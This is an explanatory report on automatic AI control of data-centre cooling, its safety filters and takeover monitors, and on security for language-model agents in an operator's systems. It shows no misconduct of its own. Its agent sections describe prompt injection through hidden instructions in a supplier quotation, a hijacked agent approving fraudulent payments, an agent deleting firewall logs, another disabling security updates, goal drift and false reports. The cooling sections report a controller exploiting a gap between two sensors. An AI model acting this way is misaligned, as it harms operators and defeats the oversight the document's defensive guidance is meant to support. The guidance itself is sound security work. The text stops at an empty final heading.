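Some data centres let an AI system adjust their cooling every few minutes without a person approving each change. Protection against bad commands therefore has to come mainly from limits that conventional software enforces on what the AI proposes.

Servers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. In a large data centre, chillers and cooling towers typically produce cold water, and air-cooling units in the server rooms use it to chill the air that the servers draw in. Conventional controllers tend to cool more than necessary, because overheating is a worse outcome than using extra electricity. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) put cooling at about 30 to 40 percent of a typical data centre's energy use in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*.

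### Google's move to direct control in 2018

In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings, which staff vetted and applied by hand. Staff learned from its recommendations, for example to spread the cooling load over more equipment, but applying them took too much effort. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, August 2018) announced that an AI system now controlled the cooling directly in several Google data centres.

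Every five minutes, software in the cloud collected readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predicted how possible actions would affect energy use and temperature. The software discarded low-confidence actions and those that would break safety limits set by staff. From the rest, it chose the action with the lowest predicted energy use and sent it to the data centre. The local control system checked the action against its own limits before carrying it out.

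If a software error or an attacker alters a command between the cloud check and the plant, the local system can still refuse it.

Staff could take the plant out of AI control at any time, and their commands overrode the AI's. Monitoring software automatically moved the plant to a neutral state if it found that the AI had broken a limit. The conventional rules remained available as a backup, and control passed to them gradually to avoid sudden changes. Google also kept the AI within a narrow operating range, giving up some savings for safety.

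Google reported using 12 percent less electricity per ton of cooling at launch and about 30 percent less nine months later. A ton of cooling is about 3.5 kilowatts of heat removed. The baseline was performance before AI control, so other changes at the sites could have contributed.

A better-known figure, a cut of up to 40 percent in cooling energy, comes from the 2016 recommendation system. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that researchers have criticised this claim for lacking peer review and reproducibility. The industry still cites it, according to *AI cooling optimization* (2026), a briefing from Uptime Institute, a data-centre research and advisory organisation. The briefing cautions that reported savings are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another site can achieve.

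It is unclear how widely Google uses the system today. *Driving sustainable innovation for society*, Google's current web page on data-centre sustainability, does not mention AI control of cooling. It gives an average power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.09 for 2025. PUE is a facility's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses, so cooling and other overheads added only 9 percent to the equipment's energy use.

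### Later trials in live facilities

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, tested a similar controller, BCOOLER, with Trane Technologies, a provider of building-management systems. The two test sites were a chiller plant on a university campus and a commercial complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Every five minutes, BCOOLER read 50 measurements and chose settings such as water temperatures and the number of pumps to run.

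In each cycle, BCOOLER generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that met fixed limits. Ten neural networks then predicted the energy use of each combination and its effect on measurements such as water temperature. The networks had the same design but different starting weights, so they disagreed most where they had little data. For a measurement with an upper limit *u*, BCOOLER kept a combination only if

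μ + ασ ≤ *u*

where μ is the networks' average prediction, σ is the spread of their predictions and α is a constant, here 1. If the limit is 27 degrees and the average prediction is 26.4, a spread of 0.5 gives 26.9 and the combination stays. A spread of 0.8 gives 27.2 and BCOOLER discards it. From the remaining combinations, BCOOLER usually picked the one with the lowest predicted energy use, adjusted for uncertainty. In 5 percent of cycles it deliberately tried a promising but uncertain combination to collect new data.

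BCOOLER and Trane's rule-based controller alternated daily for three months at each site. The researchers excluded the first two hours after each handover and compared hours with similar weather and cooling demand. BCOOLER used 9 percent less energy on the campus and 13 percent less in the commercial complex. The baseline was strong because Trane's controller had been tuned in preparation for the trial. Savings were smaller in hot weather and at high load, when the equipment was running close to capacity and BCOOLER had fewer options.

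*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts these trials as evidence for reinforcement learning in commercial cooling, but not as a broad, lasting rollout. It excludes Google's system because it requires a public primary source showing that the system used reinforcement learning rather than predictive control. Luo and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google and DeepMind, describe their core algorithm as similar to the one in Google's data centres. Whether a system is classed as reinforcement learning matters less to an operator than the limits on its commands.

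Zhan and colleagues report a newer deployment in a Chinese commercial data centre that hosts a large video-sharing website. The operator first let their reinforcement-learning controller run four air-cooling units in each of two server rooms, then six, and finally all 10 or 11. The controller was trained only on past operating records, without experiments on the plant. They compared it with the site's PID controllers, standard feedback devices that adjust each unit separately according to how far a measurement is from its target.

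| | Google data centres | Campus and commercial complex | Chinese data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Gamble and Gao | Luo and colleagues | Zhan and colleagues |
| Baseline | Performance before AI control | Trane's tuned rule-based controller | PID controllers |
| Duration | About nine months | Three months at each site, on alternate days | More than 2,000 hours during 2024 |
| Energy saved | 12%, rising to about 30% | 9% and 13% | 14–21%, air-cooling units only |
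| Broken limits | No figure | About as often as the baseline | None observed |
| Human interventions | No count | No count | No count |

All these savings figures come from the developers and their commercial partners. In the Chinese trial, the company Global Data Solutions supplied some of the funding and four of the co-authors.

The Chinese comparison is also less controlled than the alternating days in Luo's trials. Some results come from periods of a few hours selected for similar server load, and the longest comparisons were between one fortnight and the next. The controller ran the fans more slowly and opened the water valves slightly wider, which could have shifted some of the cooling work to the chillers. A short before-and-after check in each room found no noticeable change in water temperature or pump speed. The absolute energy saving was small because the air-cooling units already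 used little energy. In one room, their consumption fell from about 4.4 percent of the servers' to 3.4 percent at best.

The safety results are harder to interpret without counts of human interventions. A year without a broken limit is good evidence that the controller is safe if it ran undisturbed, but much weaker evidence if staff switched it off whenever the temperature began to climb.

### Adoption in 2026

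Most data-centre operators remain reluctant to give AI control. In *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026*, Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) asked operators which decisions they would leave to an adequately trained AI system. Only 31 percent would let it control settings such as cooling set-points within predefined ranges, down from 35 percent in 2025, and 16 percent would let it change the configuration of mechanical and electrical equipment, up from 14 percent. For analysing sensor data or prioritising alarms, the share was 71 percent. These answers measure willingness, and actual use may be lower.

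Vendors are more enthusiastic. In Uptime Institute's *The Vendor Perspective* (2026), 37 percent of vendors said they offered AI features, with cooling optimisation among the most common uses. NTT Data and Daikin planned to start testing a system in July that predicts server temperatures and adjusts cooling to match, according to Telecompaper's *NTT Data, Daikin begin AI cooling optimisation trial for data centres*. But Donnellan and colleagues found that the few organisations with experience of specialised AI are reluctant to share results because they fear losing a competitive advantage. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a survey of the research, also finds that evidence from deployments lags behind the development of algorithms.

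An operator that wants its own evidence can collect it in stages. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid cooling, recommends starting with simulation, then testing with real hardware, then running in shadow mode, as in the planned air-traffic trial. After that, the AI would control a non-critical part of the plant under supervision. The Chinese operator also expanded in stages, from four units to all of them.

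### Safety filters

Zhan and colleagues discourage overheating by including a penalty for high temperatures in the controller's reward. The penalty affects what the controller learns, but does not stop it from sending a dangerous command later. On a test installation with 22 servers and a stricter temperature limit, their controller stayed within the limit, but two other learning methods saved energy by exceeding it.

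A safety filter is a separate program between the AI and the plant. It passes on a command that meets the limits and replaces any other command with the nearest one that does:

*u* = argmin ‖*v* − *u*_AI‖², over all *v* in *S*(*x*)

Here *u*_AI is the command the AI proposes, *x* is the current state of the plant and *S*(*x*) is the set of commands permitted in that state. The filter finds the command *v* in this set with the smallest squared distance from *u*_AI and sends it to the plant as *u*.

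Suppose the air entering the servers must not exceed 27 degrees Celsius. Air leaves the cooling unit at the set-point temperature and is expected to warm by 6 degrees on its way to the servers, because it mixes with hot exhaust air. The operator keeps a margin of 1 degree for errors. The highest permitted set-point is therefore

27 − 6 − 1 = 20 degrees

If the AI proposes 22 degrees, the filter sends 20 instead, because at 22 the servers would receive air at about 28 degrees. If the AI proposes 18, the filter sends it unchanged.

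When the filter can change several settings, engineers also have to define the "nearest" safe command. Suppose the fans run at 60 percent speed and the 6-degree rise is inversely proportional to fan speed. Raising the fans to 90 percent would reduce the rise to 4 degrees and let the filter keep the set-point at 22. But fan power increases with the cube of speed, so the fans would use about 3.4 times as much electricity. The engineers decide how many percentage points of fan speed to treat as equivalent to one degree, and this determines whether the filter lowers the set-point, speeds up the fans or does some of each, so the nearest safe command isn't necessarily the cheapest to run.

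A command can also be safe for the next five minutes but make a later violation unavoidable. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) addresses this by checking whether the plant can remain safe in the future. In a simplified version, the filter plans *N* commands, *v*₀ to *v*_{N−1}, and solves

minimise ‖*v*₀ − *u*_AI‖²

subject to *x*₀ = *x* and *x*ᵢ₊₁ = *f*(*x*ᵢ, *v*ᵢ)

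where *f* is a model that predicts the plant's next state. Every planned command and predicted state must stay within its limits, and the last state must be one from which a known controller can keep the plant safe. The filter sends only *v*₀, then takes new measurements and solves the problem again. For example, it could reject a plan to switch off a chiller that cannot restart for two hours if demand is about to rise.

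If the limits are linear, finding the nearest command is a quadratic programme, a standard problem that computers can solve quickly. *Toward Multiphysics-Informed Machine Learning for Sustainable Data Center Operations* (2025) describes using thermodynamic models in this way so that a cooling controller breaks fewer limits while it learns. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* cites work in which initially training the AI on existing control data and correcting its actions led to far fewer temperature violations than adding a penalty to the reward. This comparison supports filtering, though the initial training may account for part of the improvement.

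### Takeover by a simpler controller

Another design, called a Simplex architecture, keeps a simple, thoroughly checked controller ready to replace the AI. The AI normally runs the plant, while a monitor tracks the plant's state and switches to the simple controller before recovery becomes impossible. The simple controller may waste energy, but engineers can test or prove its behaviour much more completely than that of a neural network.

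The monitor has to switch to the simple controller before the plant reaches its limit. Suppose the AI's worst permitted command would warm the air at the servers by 0.1 degrees a minute, and the simple controller needs four minutes to stop the rise. If the monitor checks every minute, the temperature could rise by 0.1 degrees before the next check and another 0.4 during recovery, so the monitor must switch at 26.5 degrees to keep the air from exceeding 27. If it checks every five minutes, it must switch at 26.1, barely above the 26 degrees at which the filter in the earlier example allows the plant to run.

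BCOOLER's trials used a version of this design. Trane's controller ran the plant by default, and BCOOLER took over only after a person turned a switch. Trane's controller took back over automatically if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a tolerable amount or failed to produce a command. Either company could also disable BCOOLER by hand. After a manual shutdown, Trane had to turn the switch again before BCOOLER could resume, which prevented it from returning before someone had looked for the cause.

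Trane's rules were familiar and predictable, but Luo and colleagues do not present them as formally verified, and the rules broke some limits about as often as BCOOLER did. Returning to conventional control therefore gives staff behaviour they know how to manage, but it does not guarantee safety.

### Wrong readings, wrong models and missing limits

A filter cannot correct a sensor error that it cannot detect. Suppose the sensor at the servers reads 2 degrees too low. The air warms by 8 degrees, but the filter calculates a rise of 6 and permits a set-point of 20. The servers then receive air at 28 degrees while the screen shows 26. A monitor that uses the same sensor will also miss the error and leave the AI in charge.

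In one of Luo's trials, BCOOLER learned to exploit a difference between two sensors' readings. The sensor inside a chiller read 2 degrees Fahrenheit higher than the one on the shared supply pipe, where the maximum was 45 degrees. BCOOLER could therefore set the chiller to 47 and still get a reading of 45 in the pipe. This saved energy without harm if the pipe sensor was correct, but if that sensor was the faulty one, the water was warmer than the limit allowed.

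The researchers also found sensors whose readings were stuck, jumped suddenly or were in different units from the limits. Automatic checks caught many of these faults, but the team discovered others only by watching BCOOLER closely or after it had lost control of the plant. Statistical drift detection can help with slow changes, but protecting against a sudden fault requires a separate sensor, such as one inside the server that shuts it down when it overheats. *Robust Predictive Output-Feedback Safety Filter for Uncertain Nonlinear Control Systems* (2022) points out that predictive filters typically require measurements of the plant's full state. A server room has sensors in only some places, so a hot spot can develop between them even when every sensor is accurate.

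The model of the plant can be wrong even when every reading is right. If staff remove a panel that separates hot and cold air, the temperature rise might go from 6 to 9 degrees. A set-point of 20 then produces 29 degrees at the servers, 3 more than the model predicts, and the margin is only 1 degree. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that even minor departures from a model's assumptions can make a predictive filter fail.

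Ordinary accuracy tests may not reveal a bad model. Trane's controller had rarely varied many of its settings, so BCOOLER's early networks learned to predict the plant's behaviour from the other measurements and often made no use of the settings. Their predictions matched past data well but could not show what a different setting would do. The team exposed the problem with tests based on engineering knowledge, such as the fact that running two chillers at low load uses more energy than running one. It then chose inputs more carefully for each prediction and trained the networks only on data from BCOOLER's own operation, although Trane's controller had produced about ten times as much data. The team came to rely mainly on the engineering tests when deciding whether to deploy a new model.

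Hazards that nobody has written down are harder to test for. The formula in the example sets a maximum temperature but no minimum, so the filter would accept a set-point of 5 degrees even if moisture condensed on the equipment. Luo and colleagues found that facility managers could easily recognise bad situations but could not list all of them in advance. Their list grew to 59 limits on settings and 24 on measurements, and they still had to revise it during the trials.

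A conventional controller avoids some hazards that its limits don't cover because it keeps to settings that staff have used for years. A learned controller often saves energy by departing from those settings. One of Google's data-centre operators praised the AI for producing colder water than normal in winter, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. At a plant with exposed pipes and no minimum temperature in its limits, a similar strategy might freeze the pipes. A takeover monitor would not help if it checked only the same limits.

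Sometimes the limits rule out every command. If a fan failure increases the rise to 11 degrees, the set-point must be no higher than 15, but the cooling unit might be unable to go below 16. Limits can also conflict when the equipment is working properly. BCOOLER's limits sometimes ruled out every combination, so it produced no command and returned control to Trane's software. The team worked with Trane to find and relax the conflicting limits.

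Wabersich and Zeilinger propose a recovery calculation that always has a solution. It temporarily relaxes the limits on the plant's state, penalising violations, and guides the plant back to conditions where the original filter works. In the example, the best available set-point is 16 degrees, which gives 27 degrees at the servers and leaves no margin. If the rise reached 13 degrees, neither the AI nor the simple controller could cool the room enough, and staff would have to reduce the computing load.

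Staff therefore need to know how to run the plant when automation cannot. Uptime Institute's *Preventing skill decay as AI use expands* (2026) raises concerns about staff performance as AI takes on more operational decisions. Hiring may not make up for any lost skills, since 53 percent of operators in Donnellan's survey struggled to find qualified candidates.

### Why physical scope is easier to limit

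Despite these failures, a cooling controller is easier to confine than a general software agent. At one site, BCOOLER could adjust only 12 settings, each within a fixed range. For example, it could set a chiller between 40 and 52 degrees Fahrenheit and run one, two or three cooling towers. It could not issue a command to delete a file or send an email, whereas an agent with command-line access is not limited to a fixed set of actions.

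Physical settings that are close in value also usually have similar effects, as with set-points of 20 and 21 degrees. A filter can therefore replace a dangerous command with a nearby safe one and preserve much of the original command's intended effect. Similar software commands can have very different effects, since changing one character in a file name can delete the wrong database. A command to delete a database has no obvious nearest safe version, so a permission system usually has to allow or refuse it as a whole.

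Heat also builds up gradually, which gives a monitor time to detect a problem and restore the old set-point. By contrast, an agent can delete thousands of records in a second, and nobody can recall data it has sent to an outsider. The time available to respond depends on the equipment, however. Densely packed servers can overheat quickly after a cooling failure, and a command that opens a circuit breaker takes effect almost at once.

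BCOOLER needed so many limits because keeping each setting within a fixed range does not make every combination of settings safe. Even with only four values for each continuous setting, it had about 10 million possible combinations before the limits reduced the number. Nobody could test them all on a live plant in every kind of weather. Filtering commands is easier, because the filter only has to check the one the AI has just proposed.

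The AI's scope stays narrow only if it has no other route to the equipment. In the Chinese data centre, a local server writes commands directly to the cooling units over Modbus, an industrial protocol whose basic form does not verify who sent a command. If the limits run on that same server, an attacker who takes it over can bypass them, so the operator also needs limits inside the cooling units. If a language-model agent can edit the file that contains the temperature limits, its real scope depends on its software permissions rather than the temperatures in the file.

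## Language-model agents with access to an operator's systems: permissions, approval and logs

Unlike a cooling controller, a language-model agent that handles purchasing or maintenance records works through software accounts, and its scope is whatever those accounts let it do. In May 2026 six cybersecurity agencies jointly issued guidance on such agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The agencies are the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC), CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) in the United States, and the national cyber centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. *Careful adoption* deals mainly with IT and refers readers to the December 2025 principles for governing AI in OT. Still, a failure in office IT can disrupt the plant. A water utility that loses its chlorine contract, for instance, may soon be unable to treat water.

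### A purchasing agent with too much access

In the agencies' main scenario, an organisation uses an agent to manage procurement approvals and messages to vendors. To avoid friction, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contract files, and reviews these permissions only once, at deployment. Over time, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's outputs and trust its actions.

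An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and inherits the agent's privileges. With carefully worded requests, the attacker gets the agent to change contracts and approve payments without triggering alerts. The audit log shows a trusted agent using its own permissions, so the fraud takes longer to discover.

Security engineers call this pattern a "confused deputy", in which a program with a lot of authority carries out a request from someone who lacks the authority to perform the action directly. The scenario is fictional, but the next section covers a real outage at Amazon Web Services that involved an AI coding agent.

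### Five classes of risk

ASD's ACSC and its partners sort the risks of agents into five classes and give a scenario for each.

| Class | What goes wrong | The agencies' scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its task needs, or someone steals its identity | The purchasing agent |
| Design and configuration | Software checks permissions only at start-up, or agents are poorly separated | An attacker takes over a scheduling component in a customer-support agent, then reaches the agents for billing and refunds |
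| Behaviour | An agent pursues its goal in an unintended way, or someone manipulates it | An insider asks a patching agent to install an update and "clean up" the firewall logs, and it deletes them |
| Structural | Errors spread among connected agents and tools | Agents keep handing each other unclear subtasks until resources run short, then accept each other's false outputs |
| Accountability | Nobody can trace an outcome to a decision or component | Several agents contribute to a wrong payment, and each log holds only a fragment of the story |

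The classes overlap. For example, the agencies classify the purchasing scenario as a privilege risk, but the single permission review is a configuration fault, the trust among agents is a structural problem, and the misleading log is an accountability problem.

Behaviour risks can arise without an attacker. The agencies give the example of an agent meant to maximise a system's uptime that disables security updates to avoid reboots. An operator that looks only for intruders would miss this, because the agent is using its own account for its own task.

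### Rebuilding the agent

Least privilege is the rule that an agent gets only the access its current task requires, and only for as long as the task requires it. Suppose a water utility applies this rule to an agent that buys spare parts. For each approved work order, the agent compares quotations and places a purchase order of up to $5,000 with a supplier already on the utility's register. The utility gives the agent tools to read work orders and quotations and to create purchase orders, but none to approve payments or edit contracts, because the task doesn't require them.

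The agent also needs its own identity, with cryptographic keys that no person or other agent shares. According to NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, people commonly share their own passwords with agents. The log then attributes the agent's actions to the employee whose password it used. The six agencies recommend that operators keep a registry of approved agents, regularly compare it with the agents actually running, and refuse access to any agent or key not on the list.

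Credentials should expire quickly. Many agents use a fixed key or a bearer token, a string of characters that grants access to whoever presents it. NIST warns that organisations often leave these strings unprotected in configuration files and logs. A thief could use a one-year token for months, but a ten-minute token would probably expire before the thief could use it. Some newer tokens require the sender to prove possession of a secret key, so a copied token is useless by itself. On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised separate guidelines on protecting tokens.

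Next, the utility puts a separate program, called a policy decision point, between the agent and its tools. The agent cannot change this program, which checks every call. A sensible rule is to allow an action *a* only if

*a* ∈ *P*(agent) ∩ *P*(requester) ∩ *P*(task)

where each *P* is a set of permitted actions and ∩ means that the action must belong to all three. The agent's set covers everything it may ever do, the requester's set covers what the person asking may do, and the task's set covers what this work order needs. The middle term prevents the confused-deputy problem. In the patching scenario, the insider was outside the privileged IT group and had no right to delete firewall logs, so an agent acting on the insider's request would have had no such right either. A request that comes from a tool, with no person behind it, should carry no authority at all.

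The utility also limits the agent to an approved list of tools and versions. If the agent asks another agent to check a delivery date, it passes on a narrow permission that expires after a few minutes, and the system records who granted it. Separate software writes the logs, and the agent has no write access to them.

| Measure | Step of the scenario it stops | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
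| Own identity | Impostors posing as the agent, confusion between its actions and an employee's | An attacker can misuse the genuine agent |
| Short-lived credentials | Use of stolen access long after the theft | An attacker inside the workflow can act while the agent is running |
| Check at every call | Contract changes and payment approvals | Harmful requests within the rules |
| Approved tool list | Use of an unvetted or altered tool | An attacker can compromise a vendor's online tool without changing its version number |
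| Expiring delegation | Lasting trust among agents | Misuse before the permission expires |
| No write access to logs | Deletion or alteration of the evidence | Genuine entries can still mislead |

The check at every call provides most of the protection in this scenario, because it would have blocked the payments however the attacker gained control. Removing write access to the logs would have made little difference, since the attacker never altered them. The log entries looked legitimate because they recorded which agent acted but not where the request came from.

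Written instructions cannot replace these measures. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) advises organisations to assume, when designing security controls, that agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities. The document is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but it may also apply to those that deploy them.

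Deciding which permissions an agent needs is harder when nobody can list its actions in advance. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to establish least privilege in that case but do not answer. The utility could give the agent too few permissions at first, review the calls that the check refuses and add a permission when a person agrees that the task needs it. Over a year, however, dozens of reasonable additions can turn into scope creep. If each new permission has an expiry date, someone must justify it again to keep it.

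### Prompt injection and the limits of filters

Prompt injection is an attack that adds instructions to the text an agent reads. It works because the model receives instructions and data in the same form. In a direct injection, the attacker puts the instructions in a request to the agent, while in an indirect injection, the attacker hides them in something the agent will read later, such as a web page. The six agencies mention phishing emails that could cause an email-monitoring agent to download malware. The water utility's agent might read a supplier's quotation with hidden instructions to ignore cheaper offers.

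Developers train models to give priority to the operator's instructions, and they add filters that look for suspicious text. Suppose a filter blocks 99 percent of malicious documents. If an attacker can submit 200 different versions and the filter's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87 percent

A stricter filter would block more attacks but also more genuine quotations, the same trade-off as with the alarm threshold for generator failures.

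Better filters cannot remove the problem entirely. Vassilev (2026) proved in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that no fixed set of guardrails can withstand every prompt from an attacker who adapts to it. According to NIST, where Vassilev works, the proof extends the logic of the mathematician Kurt Gödel to AI. Gödel showed that no consistent set of axioms that a computer can list is enough to prove every true statement about arithmetic.

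The theorem does not establish how long an attacker would need to find such an attack. According to CADE's *NIST study questions limits of fixed AI safety guardrails*, NIST concludes that organisations have to keep testing, monitoring and updating their defences, and does not take the theorem to mean that AI is impossible to secure.

Between updates, the operator depends on limits that still work after a successful attack on the model. The agent cannot approve a payment without a tool for doing so, whatever instructions the hidden text contains. ASD's ACSC and its partners also recommend separating roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator". At the utility, one agent could read quotations without access to the purchasing system and pass on only a supplier number, a part number, a price and a delivery date. An ordinary program would check that these values have the right format and that the part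 appears on the work order. A second agent would then place the order, and hidden instructions in the quotation would never reach it as text.

An attacker could still make the reader report a false price and win an order that should have gone to another supplier. Each bad purchase would cost the utility at most $5,000, but the attacker could repeat the attack, so the utility also needs a daily spending limit.

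### What the audit record has to contain

A log entry reading "purchasing agent approved payment" would not help an investigator in the agencies' scenario. Kotz's *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* summarises comments from two industry coalitions that see the same problem and ask for durable logs that clearly separate what a person intended from what an agent carried out. For the water utility, each action could have a record with eight fields.

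| Field | Example | What an investigator learns |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Order two bearings for pump 3", work order 8841 | What the person asked for, in the original words |
| Authorising person | The maintenance planner, with a verified login at 09:12 | Whose authority the agent was using |
| Model version | The exact model, its settings and its standing instructions | Which system to test again |
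| Data retrieved | The work order and three quotations, with a copy of each | What information the agent had |
| Tool call | Create order: supplier 214, two bearings, $1,860 | What the agent tried to do |
| Permission decision | Allowed, because the supplier is registered and the total is below $5,000 | Which rule let the action through |
| Approval | Not required (otherwise the approver's name, the time taken and what the screen showed) | Whether a person had a real chance to refuse |
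| Result | Order 55310, as the purchasing system reported it | What actually happened |

In this record, the fraud in the scenario would look different from ordinary work because the payment approval would have no matching instruction from an authorised person, and the data field would show that the request came from a tool. The record should also include refused calls, because an attacker often tries several actions before finding one that works.

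The policy decision point should record the call and its own decision, and the purchasing system should record the result. An agent's own account can be wrong or incomplete, as the grid control-room experiments showed, so the operator can store it as an extra item but should not use it in place of any of these fields.

ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that agents' logs can become very large and repetitive. If a utility's agents take 600 actions an hour and each record includes half a megabyte of text, the log grows by about 2.6 terabytes a year. Storing that much is affordable, but searching it for one suspicious request is difficult. The utility can reduce the volume by storing each document once and referring to it in later records. It should also remove passwords and tokens before saving anything, because an attacker who stole the log could use them.

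### Hash-chained logs

An investigator also has to know whether anyone has changed the records since the system wrote them. A hash chain makes changes visible. It uses a hash function H, such as SHA-256, which turns any input into a fixed-length string of bits. Cryptographers design these functions so that finding two inputs with the same output is infeasible in practice. For the *i*-th record *r*ᵢ, the logging software calculates

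*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ∥ *r*ᵢ)

where *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash, ∥ means joining two pieces of data end to end, and *h*₀ is a fixed starting value. Each hash therefore depends on every earlier record and on their order.

Suppose the log has 10,000 records and an auditor holds a copy of the last hash. If someone edits, removes or inserts a record at position 4,000, every hash from that point on changes. When the auditor recalculates the chain, the last hash no longer matches the copy.

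Someone who can rewrite the whole log can also recalculate the last 6,001 hashes in well under a second, and the altered chain will look consistent. The operator therefore has to regularly copy the latest hash to a system that neither the agent nor the log's administrators can change. If it does so every ten minutes, a forger can make undetected changes only to records added since the last copy.

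A matching hash proves that the records up to that point have the same content and order as when the operator saved the copy. It does not prove that the entries were true, that the system recorded every action, or that the named person gave the instruction. The chain can reveal deletion but cannot prevent it. In the purchasing scenario, a hash-chained log would pass every check, because the system recorded the fraudulent approvals in the normal way.

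### Signs that an agent has gone beyond its task

NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that breach the limits of its task or of human oversight. Their examples include moving physical actuators without authorisation and contacting outside parties. They exclude actions that result mainly from prompt injection, because an attacker instructed the agent to take them.

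The distinction helps an operator choose a remedy. After an injection, the operator has to find and close the attacker's route, whereas after an uninstructed action, it has to change the agent's goal, model or permissions. In the first hour the operator may not know which has happened, so it should block the agent's access either way.

Unusual tool use is the easiest sign to measure. Suppose the purchasing agent opens supplier contracts about twice a week, at random times. The average is 2/7 a day, and under a Poisson distribution, the standard model for independent random events, the chance of three or more in one day is

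1 − *e*^(−2/7) × [1 + 2/7 + (2/7)²/2] ≈ 0.3 percent

An alert threshold of three would therefore give a false alarm about once in 320 days, a rate similar to that of the three-sigma chart for generator predictions. An attacker who opens one contract a day would not trigger the alert, although a moving average would eventually show the rise. Even a single request for a tool outside the agent's list is worth investigating, because the agent should never make one. NIST, NSA and CISA would count some blocked attempts as near-misses, which can reveal weak controls before harm occurs.

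ASD's ACSC and its partners note that monitoring software trained on normal behaviour may not react to an attacker who uses a trusted agent's identity. Such monitoring works best when the attacker needs the agent to do something it rarely does.

Changed goals are harder to detect. The agencies recommend comparing an agent's active objective with an approved version before it acts. If the utility stores the objective in a file, a cryptographic check can detect any edit to that file. But an agent also writes plans as it works, and its goal can change in those plans while the file stays the same. An agent that starts by buying parts for work orders at the lowest price might later plan to keep every part in stock, and start ordering spares that nobody requested. A second model could compare the plan with the approved objective, though it might accept the same faulty reasoning. Counting parts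 orders that have no matching work order gives a more reliable warning.

The operator can also compare what an agent reports with what other systems record. If the agent reports that it compared three quotations and placed an order for $1,860, but the document system shows that it opened only one quotation, the report is false, whatever the cause. A conventional program can make such comparisons by matching the reference number of each tool call.

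The kind of mismatch between records suggests what went wrong. If the purchasing system contains an order under the agent's identity but the policy decision point has no record of the call, someone may have stolen the agent's credentials or found a route around the check. If the agent reports an order that does not exist, the call may have timed out or the model may have generated a false result. The comparison depends on separate sources, so the operator should not build all the logs from the agent's own messages.

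### How many approvals one person can handle

An operator could avoid many of these problems by requiring a person to approve every action, but agents act too often for that. If *N* is the number of actions an hour, *p* the share that needs review and *t* the minutes per review, the number of people fully occupied is

*N* × *p* × *t* / 60

If 2 percent of 600 actions an hour need review and each review takes five minutes, the reviews take 600 × 0.02 × 5 / 60 = 1 hour of work per hour, which would occupy one person continuously. To staff the post round the clock, the operator would need at least five people on 40-hour weeks.

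In practice, one reviewer would not be enough, because requests arrive irregularly and the reviewer could never catch up after a busy period. If requests arrive at random and each review takes exactly *t* minutes, queueing theory gives an average wait of

ρ*t* / (2(1 − ρ))

where ρ is the fraction of the reviewer's time in use.

| Share of actions needing review | Reviews an hour | Reviewer's time in use | Average wait before a review starts |
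|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 | 50% | 2.5 minutes |
| 1.6% | 9.6 | 80% | 10 minutes |
| 1.8% | 10.8 | 90% | 22.5 minutes |
| 2% | 12 | 100% | Keeps growing |

When an agent asks for permission too often, its users are likely to read each request less carefully and can learn to click "allow" automatically. NIST calls this consent fatigue and compares it with attacks in which criminals send someone so many login prompts that the person eventually accepts one. When users approve an agent's requests this way, the record names a person who approved the action but never really considered it.

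AI providers are working on "flight plans", in which a person approves a series of planned actions together. These reduce interruptions, but a loosely worded plan would recreate the broad, one-time grant in the agencies' scenario. The policy decision point has to limit the agent to the suppliers, amounts and tools named in the plan.

### Sorting actions by impact and reversibility

ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend classifying actions by potential impact, likelihood and ease of reversal, to make good use of reviewers' time. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. A utility might sort its office agents' actions as follows.

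| | Easy to reverse | Hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Low impact | Draft an email or reserve a part in the warehouse: proceed and log | Send a routine message to a supplier: proceed within fixed limits, with spot checks |
| High impact | Pause a supplier's account: automatic second check and prompt notice to staff | Pay a new bank account or delete records: a person approves first |

The agencies list system resets, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records as actions that warrant human review. They would also hold any request to delete logs until a person approves it. They suggest requiring several agents to agree on actions of moderate importance, and requiring both that agreement and a person's approval for high-stakes actions. Agreement among agents gives less assurance if they run on the same model or have read the same malicious document. If a fixed rule fails,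 such as one that refuses any supplier not on the register, the cause is likely to be different.

Whether an action can be reversed may depend on how soon someone notices it. The utility may be able to cancel an order within an hour, but not after the supplier has shipped the parts. An agent can also divide one large action into many small ones. Ten orders of $4,900 are each below the $5,000 limit but cost $49,000 in total, so the rules need to limit daily totals as well as single actions.

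The sorting itself will miss some harmful actions. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful and the rules send 90 percent of the harmful ones to a person. At 600 actions an hour, around the clock, about ten harmful actions a week would go ahead without review. The utility can accept this only if the actions it never reviews are easy to put right.

### Low-risk tasks and mission-critical work

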